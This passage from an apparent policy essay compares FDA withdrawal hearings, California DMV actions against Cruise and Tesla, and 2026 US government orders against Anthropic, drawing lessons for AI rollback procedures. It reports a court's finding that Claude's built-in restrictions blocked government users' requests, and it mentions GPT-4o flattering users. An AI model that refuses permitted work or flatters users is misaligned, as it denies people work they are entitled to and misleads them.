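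| Trial | Chemotherapy given with Avastin | Extra time before the cancer worsened (difference in medians) | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 5.5 months | 0.48 |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 0.9 months | 0.62 |
| RIBBON1 | A taxane or an anthracycline | 1.2 months | 0.64 |
| RIBBON1 | Capecitabine | 2.9 months | 0.69 |

A hazard ratio of 0.48 means that, at any given time, patients on Avastin were getting worse or dying at about half the rate of the others. All these gains were statistically significant, so the two sides were arguing about how large the effect was, not whether it existed. Patients on Avastin did not live significantly longer in any of the trials. Avastin made serious side effects more common and caused the deaths of about 1% of the patients in the breast cancer trials.

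Genentech's best argument was that Avastin might work especially well with paclitaxel, which would explain why the other trials showed less benefit. It offered to test this in a new trial and wanted to keep the approval in the meantime. The drug centre answered that Genentech itself had proposed AVADO and RIBBON1 as the confirmatory trials, and that neither clinical nor laboratory evidence supported a special interaction with paclitaxel.

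The centre also suggested that the 5.5 months may have been an overestimate, because the researchers had stopped E2100 early, after 357 of the 546 planned events (patients getting worse or dying). Stopping a trial when the results look good makes it more likely that chance has inflated them. An AI developer who stops testing after a good week can overestimate a system's performance for the same reason.

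Before the hearing, FDA told both sides to write a joint statement of undisputed facts. They agreed that Avastin's label described its risks fairly, so the hearing could concentrate on benefits. They couldn't agree on how to word the disputed issues, so FDA chose the wording.

The presiding officer, Karen Midthun, ruled against each side at least once. She refused Genentech's request for a panel other than the cancer committee, which had already voted 12–1 for withdrawal in July 2010. Pink Sheet's *Genentech's Hopes For Avastin In Breast Cancer May Rest With New ODAC* reports that she pointed to new members joining the committee. She also refused the drug centre's request to exclude evidence about the proposed new trial, according to Pink Sheet's *Genentech Gets OK To Discuss Confirmatory Study Plans At Avastin Hearing*.

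The FDA would not let Genentech argue that the agency had treated other drugs more leniently, because it judges each drug on its own merits. This kept the hearing manageable, but it is reasonable to ask about consistency. If an AI company withdraws a model for failing a test that its rivals' models would also fail, users who switch to a rival may be no safer.

The hearing on Avastin's breast cancer approval took place on June 28 and 29, 2011. The panel sided with the drug centre on every question and voted 6–0 for withdrawal, according to ecancer. On November 18, Commissioner Margaret Hamburg withdrew the approval in a 69-page decision (Karst, 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*). Avastin stayed on the market for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer. Similarly, if a company bans one use of an AI model but keeps selling the model,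 customers may still use it for the banned purpose.

### Makena

In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, an injected synthetic hormone, for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth prematurely. In Trial 002, the study behind that approval, about 37% of women on Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with about 55% on a placebo. The FDA accepted the timing of birth as a stand-in for the health of the babies.

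Trial 003, the confirmatory study, had 1,708 participants, nearly four times as many as Trial 002. About 11% of women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and serious illness or death was about equally common among their babies. The drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the company that then owned Makena asked for a hearing. Covis later bought that company and contested the proposal at a three-day online hearing in October 2022.

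Covis conceded that Trial 003 hadn't confirmed a benefit to babies, but argued that it had tested the wrong women. Most of them lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth, so a real effect in high-risk women might not have shown up. If so, the women at higher risk within each trial should have benefited more. The centre's scientists found that none of the risk factors they examined in Trial 002, including race, changed how well the drug worked, and that no group defined in advance in Trial 003 benefited.

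Covis then pointed to 87 high-risk women in Trial 003 who did seem to benefit on a new measure, the time from joining the trial to giving birth. The centre objected that this measure counted miscarriages and stillbirths the same way as live births. A related Covis analysis had suggested that women with a worse history responded better, but when the centre repeated it on similar women in Trial 002, the pattern didn't reappear. Covis called its subgroup work "hypothesis generating".

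Anyone who looks at enough subgroups will find one that seems to benefit, even if the drug is useless. With 20 independent subgroups, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A developer could just as easily find a group of users for whom a faulty model seems to work well. Repeating the analysis on other data is a good way to check such a claim, but the opponent needs the full data to do it.

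The panel had 15 voting members, including ten practising obstetricians, a biostatistician, an epidemiologist and a patient representative. Both sides had advised on what expertise it needed. It voted as follows:

- **Did Trial 003 confirm a benefit to babies?** No, 15–0.
- **Does the evidence show that Makena reduces premature births?** No, by 13 votes to 1, with one abstention.
- **Should Makena stay on the market during a new trial?** No, 14–1.

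Several members who voted against Makena thought it might still work. One said they were "basically back to square zero", and the member who abstained did so because nobody had shown that the drug was ineffective. Covis lost because it had the burden of proof. If the drug centre had needed to prove that Makena didn't work, it would probably have lost on the same evidence.

Covis also argued that keeping Makena on the market would make it easier to recruit women for a new trial. The patient representative replied that if the drug were on sale, she would find a way to get it rather than enter a trial that might give her a placebo. One member feared that withdrawal would discourage women from joining the trial, but most disagreed. Few statisticians would have thought of the patient representative's answer, which is a good reason to include users on a panel about an AI product.

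Witten recommended withdrawal in January 2023. In March, Covis offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily and asked for time to let current patients finish their 21-week courses, according to Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023). Commissioner Robert Califf and the chief scientist, Namandjé Bumpus, refused. They called continued approval "unwarranted and inappropriate" because of the drug's unfavourable balance of benefit and risk, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Their decision took effect on April 6, the day they issued it. That reasoning is consistent, but it fits poorly with the 30 months FDA had left Makena on the market.

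### Whether the hearings changed anyone's mind

In both cases, the final decision matched the drug centre's proposal. In the Avastin case, the cancer committee voted 12–1 for withdrawal before the hearing and unanimously after it. Opinion shifted more on Makena. A panel backed withdrawal by only 9–7 in October 2019, but Pink Sheet's *US FDA Panel Says Covis’ Makena Should Be Withdrawn* described the 2022 vote as not close. The hearing may have persuaded people, since the centre had by then answered Covis's explanations in detail. But the panel's membership had also changed, and Covis reported that use of the drug had fallen by 45% since the publication of Trial 003.

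Only unusual cases reach a hearing, so the staff's perfect record doesn't show that hearings are pointless. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* counts 21 withdrawn accelerated approvals for cancer drugs, and the companies gave up all of them voluntarily except Avastin's. FDA's scientists may also avoid proposing a withdrawal when they could lose the hearing.

A third drug, midodrine, suggests that the right to a hearing can also protect a maker because a regulator may prefer to negotiate if a hearing is slow and laborious enough. FDA proposed withdrawing midodrine, which treats low blood pressure on standing, in August 2010. After the request for a hearing, the agency opened a public file on what further trials the drug needed instead of scheduling the hearing, as Karst described in 2011. At the Makena hearing, Covis cited midodrine as a drug that FDA had left on the market after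 a failed study.

Patients got a public hearing and, for Makena, written answers to their main arguments. Some of the 20 public speakers warned that withdrawal would hurt Black women, who are at higher risk of premature birth, and objected that FDA was relying on a trial of mostly white Europeans. Witten replied that the data showed no benefit in any group, and that keeping an ineffective drug on the market could discourage companies from developing a better one. Other speakers worried about the long-term effects of giving hormones during pregnancy. Breast cancer patients had sent FDA many accounts of Avastin helping them. According to Pazdur's memo, these carried little weight because the women were taking Avastin along with chemotherapy, so nobody could tell which drug had helped.

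According to a comparison of the two hearings linked from Pink Sheet's *Genentech, CDER Tussle Over Avastin Hearing Panel And Format*, both companies gained extra months of sales despite losing heavily. A company with a weak case therefore has good reason to ask for a hearing.

### Where the time went

| Stage | Avastin | Makena |
|---|---|---|
| Trial results to proposed withdrawal | 13 months | 1 to 2 years |
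| Proposal to FDA granting a hearing | 2 months | 10 months |
| Grant to hearing | 4 months | 14 months |
| Hearing | 2 days | 3 days |
| Hearing to final decision | 5 months | 6 months |
| Total | 24 months | about 4 years |

Hardly any of this time was spent arguing before the panel. In the Avastin case, more than half of it passed before FDA proposed withdrawing approval, so abolishing the hearing would have saved less than a year. In the Makena case, the drug's owner requested a hearing within nine days of FDA's proposal, but FDA took ten months to grant it. Preparations, including disputes over documents, took another 14 months.

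Patients bore the consequences of this delay because both drugs stayed on sale throughout. Women with metastatic breast cancer typically lived 18 to 24 months at the time, so many who started Avastin when the trial results arrived would have died before the ruling. A company that borrows this procedure should set deadlines for the decision-maker as well as the parties. It should also decide separately at the start whether to suspend the product until the ruling.

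### The 2022 law

Congress replaced the courtroom-style hearing with a written appeal in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which became law on December 29, 2022, too late to apply to Makena. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), FDA must now explain the proposed withdrawal and offer the maker a meeting. The maker can then appeal in writing, and the public can comment. FDA must publish a response to the comments and, if the maker asks, consult an advisory panel.

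FDA first used this procedure for Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Pink Sheet's *FDA’s Pepaxto Decider* reports that this was the third time FDA had turned to senior officials from its biologics centre to help judge a dispute over one of the drug centre's products. Peter Marks, who headed the biologics centre, made the final decision and withdrew the approval on February 23, 2024. The decision came seven months after the proposal, compared with 11 months for Avastin and 30 for Makena.

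The comparison makes the new procedure look somewhat better than it is. As Healthcare Purchasing News reports, FDA understood that Pepaxto's maker wasn't selling it in the United States, so the company had no sales there to protect by prolonging the case. The law also sets no deadlines for the steps of a withdrawal, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*. Marks still credited the clearer structure, because everyone knew what had to happen and when. Richard Pazdur, who led FDA's cancer work, was less impressed and said the case had taken more than 60 meetings, according to Pink Sheet's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*.

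In December 2024 FDA published draft guidance that would speed up withdrawals further. According to Pink Sheet, the agency intends to consult a panel while it is still considering a withdrawal, and would withdraw the approval if the maker loses on the evidence, barring unusual circumstances. That would leave much less room to argue over whether an unproven drug should stay on sale during another trial, which took up a good part of the Makena hearing.

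The new process keeps an opponent, a right of reply and a decision-maker from outside the drug centre, but drops live questioning by the other side. The strongest rebuttals of Covis came from data analysis, which the centre could have submitted on paper, though one case can't show whether dropping live questioning makes decisions less accurate. For an AI rollback, exchanging written arguments over a week or two and then holding a short meeting for questions looks like a better starting point than the full hearing.

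### Where the comparison with AI weakens

The evidence at the FDA's two hearings was unusually good because researchers had assigned patients to treatments at random, so the groups differed only by chance and by the drug. AI companies can run similar experiments, such as A/B tests, on ordinary outcomes. But they can't randomly expose thousands of people to a model to see how often it helps someone build a weapon, and a very rare harm might not appear even in a large trial.

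Randomisation also doesn't help if the trial measures the wrong thing. The FDA used the timing of birth and the growth of tumours as stand-ins for benefits that later trials didn't confirm. OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o when it relied on users' approval, which flattery can increase.

Drugs also change much less than AI models. Avastin was the same drug in 2011 as in 2008, so old trials still applied to it. A developer may change a model several times during a two-month hearing, and can then claim to have fixed the fault that led to the hearing. The hearing should therefore concern one stored version, and the developer should have to show that any replacement behaves differently. A developer can often repair a model where a drug maker could only withdraw the drug, so the decision-maker needs to be able to order a fix and a retest.

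The largest difference between these cases and AI releases is legal. Genentech and Covis needed FDA's approval to sell their drugs for these uses, and had accepted a further trial as a condition of early approval. An AI developer in the United States generally doesn't need approval to release a model, so no agency has a standing role in proposing that a model be withdrawn.

A company could still copy the bargain behind accelerated approval. When it releases a model on incomplete evidence, it could name the follow-up test, the date the results are due and the result that would trigger a rollback. It should state the rollback threshold as a number. FDA had told Genentech that the follow-up trials needed to confirm the size of Avastin's effect, yet the two sides still spent 11 months disputing whether smaller gains were enough.

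## California's proceedings against Cruise and Tesla

Unlike most AI developers, a company that runs driverless cars in California needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV can take a doubtful system out of use immediately by suspending the company's permit, whereas the FDA left Avastin and Makena in use while the two sides argued.

California's DMV suspended the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023, 22 days after a crash and without first holding a hearing. The DMV's case against Tesla over its advertising of driver-assistance software went to a full hearing and took more than three years.

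### What Cruise showed officials

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Cruise, its software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. She suffered serious injuries.

Cruise could hardly have avoided the collision, but its software caused the dragging. In its suspension order, the DMV alleged that the video Cruise presented the day after the collision ended when the car first stopped. The department learned from another agency that the car had then moved again, and received the longer video on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video.

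Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). They concluded that Cruise had intended to play the full video at each meeting with officials, but that bad connections sometimes prevented this. Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging aloud and preferred to let the "video speak for itself". Two people familiar with the video found the dragging easy to miss, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). Cruise also gave the media an incomplete version because it wanted to shift the blame to the other driver.

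Both accounts could therefore be true. Cruise may have played the full video, and the officials may never have noticed the dragging. A duty to hand over evidence wouldn't prevent this. A developer could give a panel 4,000 transcripts, say nothing about the 40 bad ones, and claim to have disclosed everything. A better rule would require the developer to list the worst items in writing.

Luu, who published a detailed outline of the law firm's report, thinks the conduct the report condemned is normal in the technology industry and probably more open than that of most large technology companies. If so, an AI company's staff could easily do the same without thinking they had hidden anything.

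### The suspension

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. It left Cruise its permit to test with a safety driver. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four grounds:

- The cars were not safe for the public's operation.
- Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.
- Cruise's conduct made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
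- The safety of people on the road required immediate action.

The DMV set no end date for the suspension. It gave Cruise a list of steps and would restore the permits only when it was satisfied that Cruise had completed them.

The California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* normally requires the DMV to give 30 days' written notice before it suspends a permit to carry the public. For a testing permit, the notice period is normally 15 days. The DMV can suspend either permit without notice if the public is in danger, and it can also suspend a permit to carry the public without notice for misrepresentation. The company can argue its side afterwards. For testing permits, the California Code of Regulations' *Demand for Hearing* gives it 60 days to demand a hearing before the DMV's director or the director's representative. This is a weaker safeguard than a hearing before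 an outsider, because the director heads the department that ordered the suspension.

Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers and laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024). In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. Although the suspension was formally temporary, Cruise never again carried passengers without a driver in California.

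### Whether the quick decision was right

The DMV had good reason to doubt the cars' safety. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 of them to change how the software responded after a collision, which amounts to admitting a fault. The urgency of the fault is less clear. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the fleet drove a million miles a month, the chance of another such crash during the ordinary 30-day notice period would have been 1% to 10%.

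That is a substantial risk to take for a month of taxi rides. But the DMV didn't have the estimate in October, and it had little reason to trust Cruise's figures. There was also a narrow fix, which was to program the cars to stay still after a collision like this one. If Cruise had described the dragging plainly on October 3, the DMV could have considered ordering that change and leaving the rest of the service running. The DMV also could have acted sooner, since it took 11 days to suspend Cruise after receiving the longer video.

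Later events gave some support to the charge of misrepresentation. By January 2024 the Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA and the California Public Utilities Commission were all looking into the crash, according to Smart Cities Dive. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over crash reports that left out the dragging. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. These admissions make the DMV's charge more believable but don't prove it, because they concern written reports to a federal agency, not the meeting with the DMV.

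The law firm's findings also call for some caution, because the firm worked for the companies it was investigating. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. GM may have had little to do with the matter, but an outsider can't check. The report still became part of the official file in the Public Utilities Commission's proceeding because, according to a filing by Cruise (2024), an administrative law judge told the company to attach it to its settlement proposal.

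On this evidence, the suspension was probably right as a temporary measure. It would have been a weak final decision, because no public ruling settled whether Cruise had misled the DMV or whether the software change was enough to let the cars return.

### The accusation against Tesla

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the driver must supervise constantly. California law treats a vehicle as autonomous only at Level 3 or above, and Tesla's systems are at Level 2, according to Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*.

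The California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), served on July 28 of that year, charged that Tesla's advertising overstated what its cars could do. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla's website had also promised that if a passenger said nothing, the car would check their calendar and drive them to the likely destination. The site carried a disclaimer that drivers had to supervise the features, but the DMV argued that a disclaimer contradicting the main claims was itself misleading.

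The DMV had the burden of proof. Each side could demand the other's witness list, statements and investigation reports. If they disagreed over a document, the judge could read it privately and decide whether the other side should get it. In the Cruise dispute, by contrast, the DMV had depended on whatever Cruise chose to point out.

Tesla first argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. It also claimed a right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). In June 2024 it asked the administrative law judge, Juliet Cox, to dismiss the case, arguing that the disclaimers were clear and that "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future software updates. Cox refused because the DMV hadn't yet had a chance to present its evidence, as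 Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports.

### What persuaded the judge

The hearing ran from July 21 to 25, 2025. The DMV planned to call only two witnesses: the officer who had investigated the advertising and a legal expert who sat on the committee that maintains the automation levels. Tesla hired a polling expert, but roughly a third of buyers in Tesla's own poll were at least partly confused about what the systems could do, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* (2026).

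Tesla presumably commissioned the poll because most buyers did understand. That might be a decent result for a low-risk product, but here the third who were confused may stop watching the road. An advocate's evidence can help the other side if that side gets to interpret it.

Cox issued her proposed decision on November 20. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes her calling "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. She found "Autopilot" ambiguous, but thought a reasonable person could conclude from it that the car didn't need their constant attention. She also rejected the argument that Tesla had only been describing the future, because its advertising used the present tense.

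A layperson could understand the Tesla case. The advertisements were public, and nobody disputed that the cars needed a driver to supervise them. The judge had to decide how buyers would understand the advertisements' everyday language, which is far easier than deciding whether a monitor for AI agents works.

The Tesla case was about marketing claims, not the safety of the software. The DMV didn't have to show that the software had caused a crash, and Cox did not rule on how well it drove. Tesla could have sold the same software under a different name. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate safety investigation of 2.88 million Teslas after linking 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, to Full Self-Driving.

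### The penalty and the court challenges

Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days, the minimum the DMV had requested. Tesla called this "draconian". Cox saw no reason to expect the company to stop without such a threat. She refused the DMV's request for payments to customers because the case hadn't established any measurable financial loss.

The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, who had the final say, adopted Cox's findings on December 16 but permanently put aside the suspension of the manufacturing licence, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). He also gave Tesla 60 days to avoid having its dealer licence suspended. Tesla could stop using "Autopilot" for these features or show that they now worked at Level 3 or above, and the DMV would respond within 15 days, according to The Deep Dive's *Tesla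 Can Still Sell In California… For Now*.

The same department had therefore brought the case and made the final decision, yet its director was more lenient toward Tesla than the independent judge.

Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In January 2026 it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. On February 17, the DMV confirmed that Tesla had done enough to keep its licences.

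Tesla had sued the DMV four days earlier in a Los Angeles court to cancel the order, arguing that the DMV had never proved consumers were confused. Tesla's own poll makes that argument harder to make. Tesla also said it had never advertised the features as fully autonomous and had repeatedly warned customers against misusing them, according to Briefly's *Tesla Appeals California Autopilot Ruling on First Amendment Grounds*. Although Tesla has already complied with the order, a formal finding of false advertising could still help customers and crash victims who sue the company.

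In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California Tesla owners sue the company as a class over its self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The owners have asked the full court to reconsider. The dispute is about the standard for class actions and does not affect the DMV's findings.

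### The two cases compared

| | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Time to action | 22 days from crash to suspension | 1,237 days from accusation to final decision |
| Burden of proof | In practice on Cruise, which had to satisfy the DMV to get its permits back | On the DMV |
| Evidence | Video and the company's account, with no hearing before the suspension | Advertisements, surveys and expert testimony at a five-day hearing |
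| Who decided | The DMV | A judge proposed a decision and the DMV's director modified it |
| Remedy | Suspension with no end date | A 30-day suspension, which Tesla avoided by changing its marketing |
| Change to the system | New software for responding to collisions | New names and products, but no order to change how the cars drive |

The DMV dates its accusations against Tesla to November 2023, apparently because it amended them. Counting from then would cut the Tesla figure to about 25 months.

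As with the FDA, the hearing took hardly any of this time. Tesla waited 1,089 days for it to begin, the judge took another 118 days to write her proposal, and the director took 26. Tesla kept selling Autopilot under that name throughout. An interim measure doesn't have to shut a product down. A temporary order to remove the "no action required" sentence from the website, for example, would have burdened Tesla very little and would have been easy to reverse if it was wrong.

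### Suspending first and holding a hearing soon after

California already has a procedure that combines the speed of Cruise's suspension with a hearing like Tesla's, but it applies to companies that operate trucks and other commercial vehicles. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Hearing Procedures*, the DMV must set a hearing within 21 days of receiving a complete request, and the judge must propose a decision within 10 days of the end of the case. The suspension stays in force until the hearing ends unless a higher court orders otherwise.

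If Cruise had asked for such a hearing on October 31, a week after its suspension, the hearing would have had to take place by November 21. The judge would probably have proposed a decision in early December, before the law firm's report came out in late January. The officials and Cruise's staff could have testified about what appeared on the screen while they still remembered it.

Three weeks is too short to settle whether a complicated system is safe. The first hearing could address only whether the suspension should continue, and the regulator would need to show serious grounds for concern rather than prove its whole case. The developer would then have the burden of showing that its repair works. Courts applying due process tests also tend to require a prompt chance to respond when a government acts before holding a hearing.

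A prompt hearing limits the harm from a mistaken suspension. In the earlier example, leaving an unsafe model running caused 10 units of harm a week and suspending it caused 1, so suspension was worthwhile whenever the chance that the model was unsafe exceeded 10%. The length of the suspension doesn't change that threshold, but a mistaken suspension causes 5 units of harm if a hearing ends it after five weeks and 52 if nobody reviews it for a year. A regulator that must defend its order within three weeks also has a reason to check its evidence before issuing it.

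An AI company could write the same timetable into its rollback rules, but it would also need to decide what happens if someone misses a deadline. A restricted version could return to service if the model's critics cause the delay, but the suspension should continue if the developer causes it by withholding logs.

Hearings can be this quick only if most of the evidence exists before anything goes wrong. California's new rules, which the DMV finalised in April 2026, should help. To get a permit, a company must now submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas, and the DMV can demand information about risky behaviour, according to Inside Global Tech. To carry the public, a company must also show the DMV that its system poses no unreasonable risk of "exacerbating injury", which is what happened in the Cruise crash.

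The California DMV requires cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and requires companies to keep that data for three years. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian after the collision, so a recorder that met only this minimum could have failed to record the dragging.

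## The US government's 2026 orders against Anthropic

The US government restricted AI models in 2026 even though it has no permit to suspend, unlike California in the Cruise case. In June it ordered Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models on national security grounds. AFP's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off access and that the order drew a wave of criticism. The same month, officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and reportedly approved customers one by one. An executive order also dealt with government review of models before release.

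Mistakenly refusing one customer is easier to correct than withdrawing a model from everyone. In both cases, officials need to put their reasons in writing so that the developer can respond to them. Review before release leaves more time for a response, because customers aren't using the model yet.

An earlier dispute produced a long court record on whether the government must hear a developer before acting against it. In February and March 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain without a prior hearing. Two federal courts have issued conflicting rulings on whether that was lawful.

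### How the dispute began

The Department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system can pick and attack a target by itself. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote the existing laws.

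On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the Department's head, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. "This decision is final," he wrote. The four-page memo justifying the designation followed on March 2. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 and Anthropic received it on March 4, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

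Hegseth used two laws. The first, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will do so or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges to orders under the second law must go straight to a federal appeals court in Washington, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on March 9.

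### The case for each side

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines, and that a new version might contain hidden faults. He also cited the company's statements to the press and an occasion when one of its executives questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

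The government's argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being malicious. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some requests, and nobody can confirm what a model will refuse by reading its weights. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in that court. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a supplier embedded in military systems can't keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

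Anthropic answered that it had no access to Claude once the Department had installed it, that it had offered to help the Department change suppliers, and that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. Some of the government's conduct supports Anthropic's account. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

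Both sides accepted that the Department could stop buying from Anthropic. A customer doesn't normally hold a hearing before changing suppliers, and requiring one would be odd. But the government also publicly labelled Anthropic a security risk and stopped other companies from using it in their work for the military.

### The Mathews v. Eldridge test

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away liberty or property without "due process of law". It doesn't say how much process is due. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh three things:

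1. The private interest that the government's action affects.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and burden of the extra safeguards.

Courts don't usually put numbers on these factors, but the logic resembles the earlier calculation about delay. Suppose a mistaken designation costs a company $2 billion, and two weeks' notice has a 5% chance of preventing one. The notice is then worth $100 million, and the government should give it unless two weeks of delay would cost more. A real chance of Claude failing in combat during those two weeks could easily outweigh $100 million, so whether to give notice depends heavily on how urgent the danger is.

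Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California applied the test to the section 3252 designation and the two February announcements. On August 27 she ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first.

**The private interest.** Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, damage to a reputation requires due process only if the government has also taken away some legal right or benefit. Lin found that the government had in effect called Anthropic an adversary of the United States, and that Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work. The company estimated that the orders would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Over a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner had switched to a competing model for a contract with the FDA.

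The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had temporarily blocked the orders on March 26, which removed most of the threat.

Lin thought the risk of a mistake was serious because the memo rested on a misunderstanding that Anthropic could easily have cleared up. Two of its executives explained in written statements that an installed Claude model doesn't change and that Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers test before the Department approves it.

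On March 17 Michael still told the court that Anthropic would be reasonably likely to change Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he left out this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government later told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It thus abandoned the memo's most alarming claim soon after Anthropic could reply, without a trial.

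One weakness of the correction is that no independent engineer checked the evidence for the court. The evidence came from Anthropic's own executives, and Lin could treat it as undisputed because the government offered nothing to rebut it.

**The government's interest.** Lin accepted that national security can justify acting without warning. If the government wants to freeze a terrorist group's money, for example, a warning would give the group time to move it. She found no comparable reason here, because the Department decides when to install a new version of Claude, so its fear of a future version did not create an emergency.

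The extra procedure would also have placed little burden on the government. Lin relied on earlier rulings about groups that the government had labelled terrorist organisations or Chinese military companies. Under those rulings, the government must notify the organisation, disclose the unclassified material it plans to use, and accept a written rebuttal, unless it shows a specific need for urgency. An exchange like this could take a week or two.

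The Department also gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Two weeks of notice would have been about 8% of that period, so it is hard to argue that the Department had no time to consider a written response. The long removal period doesn't prove that the danger was imaginary, since a department may urgently want to replace a product and still be unable to do it overnight.

Lin also ruled for Anthropic on other grounds, finding that the government had retaliated against protected speech, that openly insisting on contract terms isn't sabotage, and that nothing in the file showed the Department had considered less intrusive measures. The Department's rules required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it. The official trying to win the negotiation therefore also assessed how dangerous Anthropic was, which separation of functions is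 meant to prevent.

These other grounds affected the remedy. In the earlier cases about terrorist groups and Chinese companies, the courts found only procedural faults and left the designations in place while the government repeated the process. Lin cancelled Anthropic's designation because she had found substantive faults too. A developer that wins only because it was denied a hearing may still be off the market while it waits for one.

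### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the dispute over the military operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He found this enough to count as a risk under the Act's broader definition, whatever Anthropic's motives. On the lack of an off switch, the court answered that the Department will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one through training, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned blog post that quotes the opinion at length.

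The Act normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion. An agency with an urgent national security reason can delay both, but must provide them as soon as practicable. Anthropic argued that the Department had no such reason. The same three judges had called the meaning of "urgent" a novel and difficult question in April, when they refused to pause the exclusion, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

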